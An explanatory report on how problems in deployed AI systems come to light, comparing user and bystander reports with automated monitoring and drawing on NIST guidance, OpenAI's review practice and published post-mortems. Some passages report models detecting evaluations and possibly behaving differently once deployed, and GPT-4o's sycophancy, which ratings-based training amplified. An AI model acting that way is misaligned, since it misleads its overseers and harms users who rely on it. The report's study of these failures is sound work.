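# Getting users and affected people to report AI problems, alongside automated monitoring

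## Two ways to learn that a deployed AI system has gone wrong

Hospitals, banks, employers and governments now use AI systems to draft medical notes, screen applications and answer questions from the public. Those responsible for a deployed system have two main ways of learning that it has gone wrong. One is automated monitoring, in which software checks the system's inputs, outputs, actions or performance, whether or not anyone has complained. The other is reports from people who used the system or were affected by what it produced.

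In a hypothetical example, a clinic uses an AI tool that listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. When a doctor prescribes two doses of one drug for different times of day, the draft sometimes omits the second. A patient who should take ten milligrams of hydrocortisone on waking and five in the afternoon goes home with a record that lists only the morning dose.

The company that built the tool has access to every draft, perhaps thousands a day. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers commonly run fast filters on each exchange in real time and slower checks on stored logs. Most such checks would pass this draft because the tool responded on time, the text contains nothing offensive, and the sentence about hydrocortisone is grammatical and medically plausible. A check that compared every number in the transcript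 with every number in the note would find the missing five, but somebody has to think of writing it. The company might also detect the problem indirectly from doctors' edits. If doctors have corrected the medication line more often since the last update, a chart of their edits would show the increase, though not the reason for it.

The doctor knows what she said, so if she reads the draft before signing, she will probably notice the error, type in the second dose and call the next patient. Her correction protects this patient, but it doesn't help other doctors unless she also tells someone about the error.

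The patient, by contrast, encounters the fault at home. He may read the visit summary and remember the doctor mentioning the afternoon, or he may not remember, take the one tablet and feel faint by evening. He has never seen the tool and may not know it was in the room. To him the mistake looks like the doctor's or the pharmacy's, and if he complains, he will probably blame one of them.

### Why testing before release does not settle it

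The developer could sometimes have caught this error before selling the tool, but tests before release leave much uncertain about how an AI system will behave in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives several reasons. Testers work in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. AI systems can also give different outputs for the same input, so the tool might include the second dose in the laboratory and omit it in the clinic. And some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently once deployed.

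*Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief, makes the stronger claim that the most serious risks of advanced systems often emerge only after deployment. The dose example needs only the weaker claim. A tester who had thought of split doses could have tested for them. Once a doctor reports the fault, testers can add split doses to their tests. Rao and colleagues describe this loop, in which findings from real use make the next round of tests more realistic.

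### What to call it

The dropped dose was a *flaw* from the day of release, meaning a repeatable fault in an AI system, whether or not it has yet hurt anyone. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) limited the term to unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use a wider definition, which covers conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a stated or unstated policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The wider definition seems better for this purpose because, under the earlier one, a developer that knew about the dropped doses and shipped the tool anyway could argue that nothing unexpected had happened.

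If the doctor spots the gap and fills it, the event is a *near miss*, because it could have caused harm but did not. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, as when the patient takes too little and falls ill. *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), makes a similar distinction between actual and potential harm, but calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard".

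Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes them. By contrast, a "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act must involve death, serious harm to health or another listed outcome, so a fainting spell might not qualify. Two tallies of "AI incidents" may therefore cover quite different events.

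Whether a reporting scheme accepts near misses matters because they are probably far more common than harmful events. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, along with an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. These ratios can't be assumed to apply to AI, but if similar ones do, a scheme that accepts only reports of harm will miss most chances to learn about a flaw early.

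A *user report* is a message from someone who used the system, saying that it did something wrong or harmful. The doctor can send one, but strictly the patient cannot, because he never used the tool. He and the daughter who fills his pill box are *affected persons*, people whom an AI system's behaviour affects, whether or not they used it. The distinction matters because the feedback button is on the doctor's screen, where the patient and his daughter can't use it.

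"Self-reporting" is the most ambiguous of these terms. It can mean that individuals volunteer what happened to them or what they did, as when a patient describes his fainting spell or a doctor admits that she signed a note without reading it. Wei and Heim use the word in roughly this sense when they write that people who come forward about near misses should not face punishment. It can also mean that a company discloses problems in its own AI systems to a regulator or the public, which is called *developer self-reporting*. The two need separate names because the motives differ. The patient wants his dose corrected, while the company may be handing evidence to its customers, its competitors and the authority that can fine it.

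### Who can report, and to whom

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out a standard form for the OECD with 29 items, seven of them compulsory. One compulsory item asks how the reporter is connected to the event. The options include a user, an affected stakeholder, someone at the organisation that developed or provided the system, a public-interest body, a government, and anyone else with knowledge of what happened. The OECD intends anyone to be able to report, but in practice these people know different things about an event.

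| Who reports | In the dose example | What they can add | Likely first recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The doctor | What the note should have contained | The clinic's support desk, or a feedback button in the tool |
| Bystander or other affected person | The patient, or his daughter | What happened afterwards, away from the system | The clinic; sometimes the police or the press |
| Outside researcher | An academic who runs scripted consultations through the tool | Whether the fault repeats, and under what conditions | The developer's security or safety form |
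| Employee | An engineer at the developer | What the company knew, and when | A manager; a regulator if that fails |
| Business customer | The clinic | A pattern across its own doctors, with logs | The developer |

People often report a problem first to someone who cannot fix it. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll on faulty consumer products, in which 81% of people who had reported a problem went to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and 10% to a government agency. The poll was not about AI, but people probably also report AI problems to whoever sold them the product or provided the service.

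For the patient, that means the clinic, which uses the system. Within a day, it can correct his record, ring other patients on split doses, warn its doctors and switch the tool off. It cannot repair the model, but it can report the problem to the provider. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that under EU law, organisations using high-risk systems must monitor them, keep the logs they control, and notify the provider of a serious incident before notifying the authorities. Guidance from the US state of Oregon, *Attachment E User Feedback*, sets a plainer test for the owner of an AI product. Before continuing to use it, the owner should be able to say that a human will see each flag and that repeated problems will lead to changes in the system.

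The developer can reproduce the fault and fix it for every customer at once if the report reaches the right team with enough detail. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems. Four of them belonged to Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and each accepted reports only about its owner's products. Three of those four were for security vulnerabilities, so they would not cover a note-taking tool that leaves out a patient's tablet. Developers told the researchers that to fix a problem they need to know the model, its version and how the person accessed it, but most of the forms collect only the model's name or leave the rest to free text. The researchers also found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models might share the weakness. If two rival note-taking tools omit doses for the same underlying reason, the second company may not learn of the fault until it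 receives its own complaint.

Where the law gives it the power, a regulator can compel disclosure of records, order a correction or impose a penalty, which neither of the others can do. Wei and Heim find that letting the public report to regulators has improved product safety in other industries, especially where enforcement can follow. These powers also deter some people from reporting, especially those who fear blame. American aviation addressed this by having NASA run its main voluntary reporting scheme, since NASA does not regulate airlines and cannot impose fines. Wei and Heim add that regulators may not be eager to solicit reports that reflect badly on their own supervision.

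Independent bodies can't fix an AI system or compel a company to act, but they can publish cases, compare them across companies and check what companies say about themselves. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends that governments support this work, and observes that voluntary initiatives already do most of the reporting. However, they lack enough detailed reports. A case such as one patient feeling faint in one clinic does not make the news, and the OECD, whose own monitor began with press coverage, concedes in *AI Incidents* that media and academic reports are likely to be a small subset of what happens. Wei and Heim note that the existing databases often lack the detail needed to learn from a case.

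At present, the person who notices a problem mostly has to tell all these recipients themselves. In other fields, a single contact point can pass reports on. The US Coast Guard runs one, the National Response Center, which takes reports of chemical spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea and sends each to the responsible agency. A similar center could handle reports of AI problems, but it would need an organization to run it.

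### What NIST asks for

Since 2023, when it published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that lists outcomes to aim for, NIST has asked organisations both to monitor AI systems and to take reports from users and affected people. In NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), Measure 2.4 covers monitoring a system's functionality and behaviour in production, and Measure 3.3 covers processes for end users and affected communities to report problems and appeal outcomes. Measure 3.3 also includes integrating this feedback into the metrics used to evaluate the system, so a complaints inbox alone would not meet it. Other items cover gathering and prioritising feedback from outside the team that built or deployed the system (Govern 5.1) and telling affected communities about incidents and errors (Manage 4.3). NIST is now revising the framework.

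NIST explains in a companion playbook that many of a system's effects may not be visible or recognisable to the people who develop and deploy it. It advises organisations to compare what users and communities tell them with internal measures of performance, track how quickly they respond to errors, and measure both how many people give feedback and how many know that they can. That last measure would matter in the clinic, because a lack of complaints about doses is very weak evidence that the doses are right if patients have never heard of the tool.

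The 2026 report by Rao and colleagues, AI 800-4, records what practitioners find difficult rather than recommending what to do. It draws on three workshops that NIST held in 2025, with more than 250 participants in all, and a review of 87 papers. Workshop attendees expected users to ignore automated feedback requests such as pop-up surveys, or to answer them only when unhappy. People also stay silent when reporting is too burdensome or when they don't know it is possible, according to research that Rao and colleagues cite on aggregated individual reporting, a proposal for pooling many people's accounts of one system. Other attendees did not know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security hole, and some complained of a "lack of incentives to report incidents".

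These remarks come from workshop notes, so they show what specialists worry about, not how often it happens. Still, if people who work on monitoring are unsure where a report should go, the patient probably won't know either. Rao and colleagues leave several questions open: who should monitor, how to balance automated checks with human ones, how to reduce the burden on the end user, and who can act on a problem once somebody finds it. The last question is awkward in the dose example because the patient may be the first to find the fault, but only the clinic can protect him that afternoon, and only the developer can stop it happening at the next clinic.

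## What automated monitoring detects and where it stops

The company that built the note-taking tool can compare thousands of consultations at once, which neither the doctor nor the patient can do. It needs records to do this, so monitoring begins with logging. A typical log entry holds the input, the output, the time, the account and the model version. Logs for agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as sending emails or running code, also have to cover each action.

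Often no single company holds the whole record. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes the developer that trains a model, the host that runs it on servers, and the application developer that builds the product people use. OpenAI fills all three roles for ChatGPT, but the maker of a clinic tool may well rent its model from another company. In that case the toolmaker has the drafts, while the host processes the same text for a customer that expects confidentiality. Neither has the patient's later test results, which stay with the clinic.

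### From log to alert

Software then scores the logged material, or each message as it arrives. *Classifiers* do much of this work. They are programs that estimate how likely a message, conversation or action is to belong to a predefined category, such as fraud or threats of violence. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers alongside reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file with digital fingerprints of known material. In October 2025 OpenAI described classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time.

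A check can also run before an agent acts. OpenAI's "dots" are always-on agents that work across a person's apps, and the company's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check that runs before they take action. Such a check can prevent harm that a log review could only find afterwards.

A message that looks harmless alone may be worrying after twenty others, so OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to recognise subtle warning signs across long conversations. The company has also tested "safety summaries", which carry relevant context from one conversation to another. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, OpenAI reported that the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Judging by the accuracy score, some summaries probably contain errors, which would matter if anyone relied on a summary without opening the chat.

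Unlike a classifier, clustering doesn't need a category to look for. It groups similar conversations, and a person then looks for groups that seem odd. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, built the best-known early example, Clio, to study how people used its models. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues explained in *Clio* (2024) that a model first summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software then groups summaries with similar meanings, and a model titles each group and arranges the groups into a hierarchy. The system drops groups that are too small, so that an analyst can't identify one person.

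Clio found a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, which no single conversation would have revealed. It also showed that Anthropic's classifiers had sometimes wrongly flagged job seekers working on their own CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing combat. Anthropic later used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports on the kinds of work people do with Claude. By 2026 its researchers were using similar privacy-preserving methods to look for subtle harm to users.

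Clustering might still miss the dropped dose. The faulty notes would be grouped with the correct ones, since both are about hydrocortisone and an omission adds no words to distinguish them. Clustering the doctors' corrections would probably work better, because an analyst could spot a pattern such as "doctor adds a second daily dose" without having anticipated it.

Finally, somebody has to decide what score triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more harmful conversations but also flags more harmless ones.

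### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a chatbot handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The classifier would look excellent in a laboratory test with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless conversations, raising 900 correct alerts and one false one.

In real traffic, the 900 correct alerts come with 99,999 false ones (0.1% of 99,999,000), so fewer than 1 in 100 alerts is real. Screening for rare diseases has the same problem. If the disease is rare enough, false positives outnumber true ones even when the test has a small error rate among healthy people.

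Reading every alert, at about five minutes each, would take roughly 1,000 people working full days. If the company has 50 reviewers, they can read 5,000 alerts. If they chose alerts at random, they would find about 45 of the 1,000 harmful conversations. Another 855 that the classifier had correctly flagged would still be in the queue.

The company could hire more reviewers, raise the threshold, or add a slower, more thorough automated check between the classifier and the reviewers. The table gives invented figures for the last two options, with the same 50 reviewers. The stricter threshold catches 60% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.005% of harmless ones. The second check keeps 90% of the correct alerts and 2% of the false ones.

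| Set-up | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Harmful conversations that reviewers reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 900 | 99,999 | 0.9% | About 45 |
| Stricter threshold | 600 | About 5,000 | 11% | About 536 |
| Original classifier plus second check | 810 | About 2,000 | 29% | 810 |

With the stricter threshold, the classifier catches fewer harmful conversations, but reviewers reach twelve times as many harmful ones because they spend less time on false alarms. The second check does better still, though its figures are optimistic because they assume it rarely repeats the first classifier's mistakes. Two models trained on similar data may well be wrong about the same conversations.

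None of this helps find the 100 harmful conversations that the original classifier never flagged. They are scattered among almost 100 million others, about one in a million. If all 50 reviewers stopped reading alerts and sampled unflagged conversations instead, they would expect to find one harmful conversation every 200 days. A company can therefore measure fairly well how many of its alerts are false, but it will struggle to learn from its own traffic how many harmful conversations it misses.

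Real problems are sometimes more common than this. Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics program at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, quotes OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages indicate possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. That is one message in 10,000, ten times the rate in the example, but still only about 8% of the original classifier's alerts would be correct. False alarms take up reviewers' time, and each one may also lead a stranger to read somebody's private conversation.

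### Who reads the flagged chats at OpenAI

OpenAI has described its review process in more detail than its results. According to its April 2026 statement on community safety, trained staff assess a flagged account or conversation in context, including the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the alert, decide that the user broke the rules, or escalate the case. OpenAI bans users for serious violations, and banned users can appeal. It investigates a limited number of cases in more depth and notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people.

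In an earlier statement, OpenAI wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may receive an alert if the system and human reviewers detect possible acute distress. In October 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that had found cases where these alerts failed.

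The April statement gives no figures for alerts, reviewers or waiting times. The earlier one mentions a "small team" for users who plan to harm others. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages. We would expect this from the arithmetic above, but the description doesn't include how long the queue is or which cases wait longest.

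OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). Without knowing how many cases staff investigated, a reader can't tell whether the figure reflects careful selection or a backlog. OpenAI plans to begin publishing safety reports in early 2027. In November 2026, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would evaluate its models and safeguards, including its monitoring systems.

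Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, used leaked documents to show that OpenAI also has people read users' prompts to improve its models, and that those prompts can include sensitive personal information. This is separate from safety review, so someone may have read a user's chat without anyone having checked it for danger.

The most serious known case concerns a decision OpenAI made after detection. In June 2025 the company detected activity related to gun violence on a ChatGPT account and banned it, but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the account's user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school. Jung Ho-sun (2026), a lawyer writing for the South Korean outlet iNews24, sets out what the parties accept and what they dispute. OpenAI says the conversations justified a ban but did not meet its higher internal threshold for calling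 the police. The victims' side claims that the safety team recommended calling the police and that executives overruled it. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that the lawsuits blame the company's global affairs team in particular. OpenAI denies this.

Nobody has yet proved how specific the conversations were, or that a call would have prevented the killings. But the ban shows that the software had detected the problem, and a better classifier would not have changed the decision that followed. Jung also identifies an incentive not to screen conversations. A court may treat a company that actively screens them as being in control of the risk, so that company could face more liability than one that never screened.

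### Problems that users won't report

Monitoring is most useful when users have no wish to complain, and the clearest case is deliberate misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described a cluster of accounts that used ChatGPT to promote a self-described expert community based in Israel. The operators were getting what they wanted, so they had nothing to report. Readers might have found the resulting posts suspicious, but could not have traced them to particular ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI's investigation began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a much larger operation, including a website with misattributed academic work.

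Users may also enjoy something that is bad for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant was distorting people's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this harm. If that holds elsewhere, a company that judged its chatbot by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would be led to make such conversations more common.

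In other cases the user is suffering but cannot identify the cause. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation by The Observer, describes Jim, a 51-year-old sign-maker who talked for hours at a time to Grok, xAI's chatbot, and came to believe that it was alive. As he deteriorated, his family called paramedics and took him to hospitals, but they also encouraged him to use his laptop because nothing else kept him still. Jim suspected the chatbot but couldn't make anyone understand him. His doctors now believe that his chatbot use caused a psychotic episode, though it took months for anyone to make the connection.

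During those weeks, nobody around Jim could have written a useful report, but his chat log contained the whole escalation. Researchers have since begun to study such logs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) is one example. People sometimes report this kind of harm later, and the Human Line, a support group for people who have had such experiences, has collected 376 self-reported cases of psychiatric emergencies. But these people had to recognise what had happened to them before they could describe it, and monitoring does not depend on that recognition.

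It is less clear how well companies detect such cases. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or 560,000 people if it has 800 million users. It said the figure may change significantly as it learns more. Members of its advisory council on wellbeing do not know how the company arrived at the figure, according to the Observer investigation, and OpenAI has not disclosed its detection method. At a rate this low, false alarms on a few hundredths of a percent of users could account for much of the total, so the estimate is hard to interpret without the error rate.

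### What monitoring misses

Until recently, OpenAI's monitoring would not have helped someone in Jim's position. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which carries reporting by The New York Times, describes an investigations team that searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child exploitation material. The team was not yet searching for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, even though the company had the conversations on its servers.

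The same gap can persist after a company has defined a category. In an interview with The Observer, Tom Pollak, a neuropsychiatrist at King's College London, suggested that safeguards such as crisis helplines suit acute moments, while the danger may lie in long conversations that slowly validate distorted thinking. A classifier for explicit suicidal statements could work as designed and flag nothing in such a conversation. Clustering may help find faults that nobody has named, but an analyst still has to recognise that a group of friendly, enthusiastic chats is a problem.

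Automated monitoring also misses consequences outside the conversation, and better classifiers won't fix this. The log of the clinic's tool ends when the doctor signs the note, several hours before the patient feels faint. Stein and colleagues give the example of recruiters who use AI systems to screen CVs and may discriminate against applicants because of their names. Each rejection can look reasonable on its own. If many employers rely on the same few systems, one bias could shut the same people out of many jobs, and no single employer's log would show it. Stein and colleagues therefore want governments to link records of how people use AI with data on what happens afterwards, including incident reports and surveys of affected groups. They note that American drug regulators already combine population-wide data with individual doctors' observations.

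Developers who release a model's weights, the numerical values needed to run it, may have no log of its use. If a cloud company hosts the model, that company still processes the usage data. But a clinic could run the model on its own computer, perhaps to keep patients' records in the building. The clinic could monitor the tool itself, though a small clinic is unlikely to have the staff. The developer would receive nothing automatically. Stein and colleagues expect that collecting data at scale from many small hosts would be difficult, which leaves the developer dependent on what people choose to tell it.

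Even where the log exists, the engineers who could fix a fault may not have permission to read it. A hospital has good reason to forbid a software company from browsing consultations, and users of a general chatbot also expect privacy. OpenAI limits its reviewers' access to user information and requires them to work within secure systems. Methods like Clio's offer a compromise, but a rule that drops small groups to prevent analysts from identifying individuals will also drop rare faults. A missed afternoon dose of hydrocortisone, for example, may affect only a few patients at any one clinic.

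Consent can get around this last obstacle. Stein and colleagues mention "data donation", in which people agree to share their own records for study. A user who reports a bad answer and attaches the conversation does this on a small scale. The doctor could remove the patient's name from the faulty draft and send it with a line explaining which dose is missing. An engineer who isn't allowed to search the clinic's notes could then read that draft.

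## Faults that users and bystanders noticed first

Once the doctor has sent in the faulty draft, the company still has to work out whether the error is a one-off or a sign of a wider flaw. Developers rarely publish what happens at that stage, but OpenAI and Anthropic have done so for three faults that their tests missed and that later drew complaints. Federal records document a fourth case, in which school bus cameras filmed driverless taxis illegally passing the buses.

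These cases don't show how often people notice faults before tests do. A company has little reason to publish a post-mortem on a complaint that led nowhere or a bug that tests caught before release, so the published cases over-represent complaints that turned out to be right. The cases are more useful for seeing how a fault gets past tests that looked thorough.

### GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025

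On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that this behaviour raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

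The update had generally looked good in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model through fixed sets of test questions. The safety evaluations mostly concerned harm by malicious users, which was not the problem here. In an A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one by giving it to some users, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it.

Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some said it felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while and had researchers working on related problems, but it did not require updates to pass a sycophancy test before release. Managers therefore had to weigh good numbers against a few colleagues' unease. They launched the update, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

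Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. That night they changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation, to reduce the worst of it. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted roughly five days.

It is hard to say how much of this speed was due to users. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, thanked everyone who had spoken up, but the company's later account lists user feedback as only one of the signals that staff were watching. OpenAI's own testers were the first people known to have sensed a problem, before any of the public complaints. The case is therefore better evidence for listening to human judgement in general than for user reports. Users were also at a disadvantage because OpenAI had expected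 the change to be subtle and had not announced it, so anyone who thought that ChatGPT had become oddly gushing that Friday had no notice to check.

### Ratings and problem reports

Before the launch, OpenAI had a great deal of user feedback in the form of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but these probably made the fault worse. During this stage of training, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, the ratings likely amplified the shift toward sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish a test of the ratings on their own, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

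Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is about to quit his job and put his savings into a food truck. One reply calls the plan brave, while another asks how many months the savings would last. If 80 in 100 people would give the first reply a thumbs-up, and only 60 in 100 the second, training on ratings will favour the first. The new model will then score higher in an A/B test that counts the same ratings. OpenAI's A/B tests used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so a similar signal helped both to train the model and to judge the result.

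Unlike a rating, a problem report can describe what was wrong with a reply. The man's sister, reading the conversation over his shoulder, might write that the chatbot had encouraged him to risk money he couldn't afford to lose. An engineer could start investigating from her message alone, whereas one thumbs-down among thousands barely changes an average. For some faults, as with the Claude conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, more serious cases may get better ratings.

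The same button can collect both ratings and problem reports. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and Anthropic asks people to report poor answers with the thumbs-down button in its Claude apps. A company that only counts the clicks has ratings, but it gets a problem report when a user adds a sentence of explanation and somebody reads it.

### Three bugs in Claude, August and September 2025

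Everyone who received the GPT-4o update got the same flattering model. Anthropic's faults in the summer of 2025 were harder to see because they affected only some requests, and in different ways.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* dates the first bug to 5 August, when the company's system began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, a feature still in preparation. The bug initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Users began to complain of worse answers in early August, but staff could not distinguish these complaints from normal variation in feedback.

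Changes on 25 and 26 August then introduced two more bugs. One occasionally made the model choose very improbable text, such as a Thai word in the middle of an answer to an English question, or obvious syntax errors in code. The other arose from a shortcut that was meant to find the most probable next words but sometimes returned completely wrong results. Anthropic had unknowingly hidden this bug since December 2024 with a workaround for a related problem, and exposed it by removing the workaround.

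On 29 August, a change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the first bug much worse. Complaints jumped that day, but staff did not immediately connect them with such a routine change. At the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

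Anthropic fixed the corrupted text on 2 September and the misdirected requests on 4 September, 30 days after that bug began. The second fix reached all of Anthropic's own platforms and Google's cloud service by 16 September, but had not fully reached Amazon's when Anthropic published its account. Engineers reversed the change that caused the third bug for one model on 4 September, then for another on 12 September after noticing user reports that matched the bug.

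Anthropic says its evaluations did not capture the problems users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, and that it had relied too heavily on noisy tests. Misrouted requests might barely change the score on such a test. If a test of 1,000 questions ran through the same servers as customers' requests, a misrouting rate of 0.8% would send about eight questions to the wrong server. If Claude normally got 80% right but got all eight of those wrong, its score would fall by only about 0.6 percentage points, whereas luck alone would typically move the score by about 1.3 points on a fresh set of questions.

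The effect was much larger for a few users. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-ups were likely to go there too, so one programmer could have had repeated problems while a colleague noticed nothing. An average over all requests would hide this, but the first programmer could have described it clearly. The complaints seemed contradictory because the effects were so uneven. Three bugs were producing different symptoms on different platforms, and many customers had no symptoms at all.

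Privacy controls slowed the investigation further. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not read the ones they needed to reproduce a bug. Examples that users sent in helped the engineers isolate the causes.

### Complaints that turn out to be wrong

Complaints about a model getting worse often turn out to be unfounded, which makes Anthropic's slowness in early August easier to understand. In late August the company acknowledged one of the faults, a decline in Claude Opus 4.1 that lasted 56.5 hours. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, thought the acknowledgment notable because such complaints are so often unfounded. Willison, a programmer who has followed these models closely, was giving an impression rather than a count, but there is good reason to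 believe it.

A chatbot's answers vary in quality even when nothing has changed. If it has a million users and one in a thousand has an unlucky week, a thousand people will have good reason to say it has got worse. Some will post about it, and others who had blamed their own prompt for a bad answer may decide they have seen the same decline. Staff then face much the same problem as reviewers whose alerts are mostly false. Even in early August, many of the complaints probably came from people whose requests had all gone to the right server.

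Persistence and detail can both make a complaint more credible. Anthropic opened its investigation when the reports became more frequent and persisted through late August. That is a reasonable rule, but it meant that the people affected first waited longest. A vague complaint such as "Claude feels dumber this week" fits a real fault and an unlucky week about equally well, but bad luck is a poor explanation for a Thai word in an answer about spreadsheets. A company that waits for many complaints before looking at any, vague or specific, will be slow to learn of a rare but unmistakable fault.

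### Claude Code, March and April 2026

About six months after those fixes, Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints this time to three changes in the product around the model.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | 34 | Faster answers that users found less intelligent |
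| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions, with a bug that kept clearing it | 26 March | 10 April | 15 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April | 4 | Poorer code |

The first change was a deliberate trade-off. At high effort, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. Anthropic's tests indicated that medium effort would be slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, and the company announced the change to users inside the product. The tests may well have been accurate, but they could not measure how much intelligence programmers were willing to give up for speed. When people complained, Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on the default, and after further complaints the company reversed the change.

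The second change contained a bug. Anthropic meant to clear Claude's earlier reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the software cleared it again on every turn after that, so Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic believes the bug also made people reach their usage limits sooner.

Human reviewers, automated code reviews, several layers of software tests and employees who used Claude Code all missed the bug. It appeared only in stale sessions, and two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only inside the company, made it harder for staff to reproduce. Many employees were also using a test version, so customers could better see how the public version behaved. Even with customers' reports, Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

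The third change told Claude to use at most 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, at most 100 in its final answer. Anthropic tested it for several weeks before introducing it and found no decline. During the investigation, staff ran a broader set of evaluations that they had not run before the launch, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction in its next release. The complaints that started the investigation in early March cannot have been about this instruction, which Anthropic added in mid-April, but they led staff to do the wider testing that found the fault.

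Anthropic said that people who used Claude Code's feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online had ultimately allowed it to identify and fix the problems. Some of those users had felt ignored for weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some customers cancelled their subscriptions. One engineer complained that people had made users question the quality of their own work.

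Many users also suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and was secretly rationing it. The company acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but said that it never intentionally degrades its models and that the faults had specific technical causes. Users were right that the product had got worse, but their explanation remains unproven. Customers can see a bad answer but not the server or setting behind it, so investigators should usually trust their reports more about symptoms than about causes.

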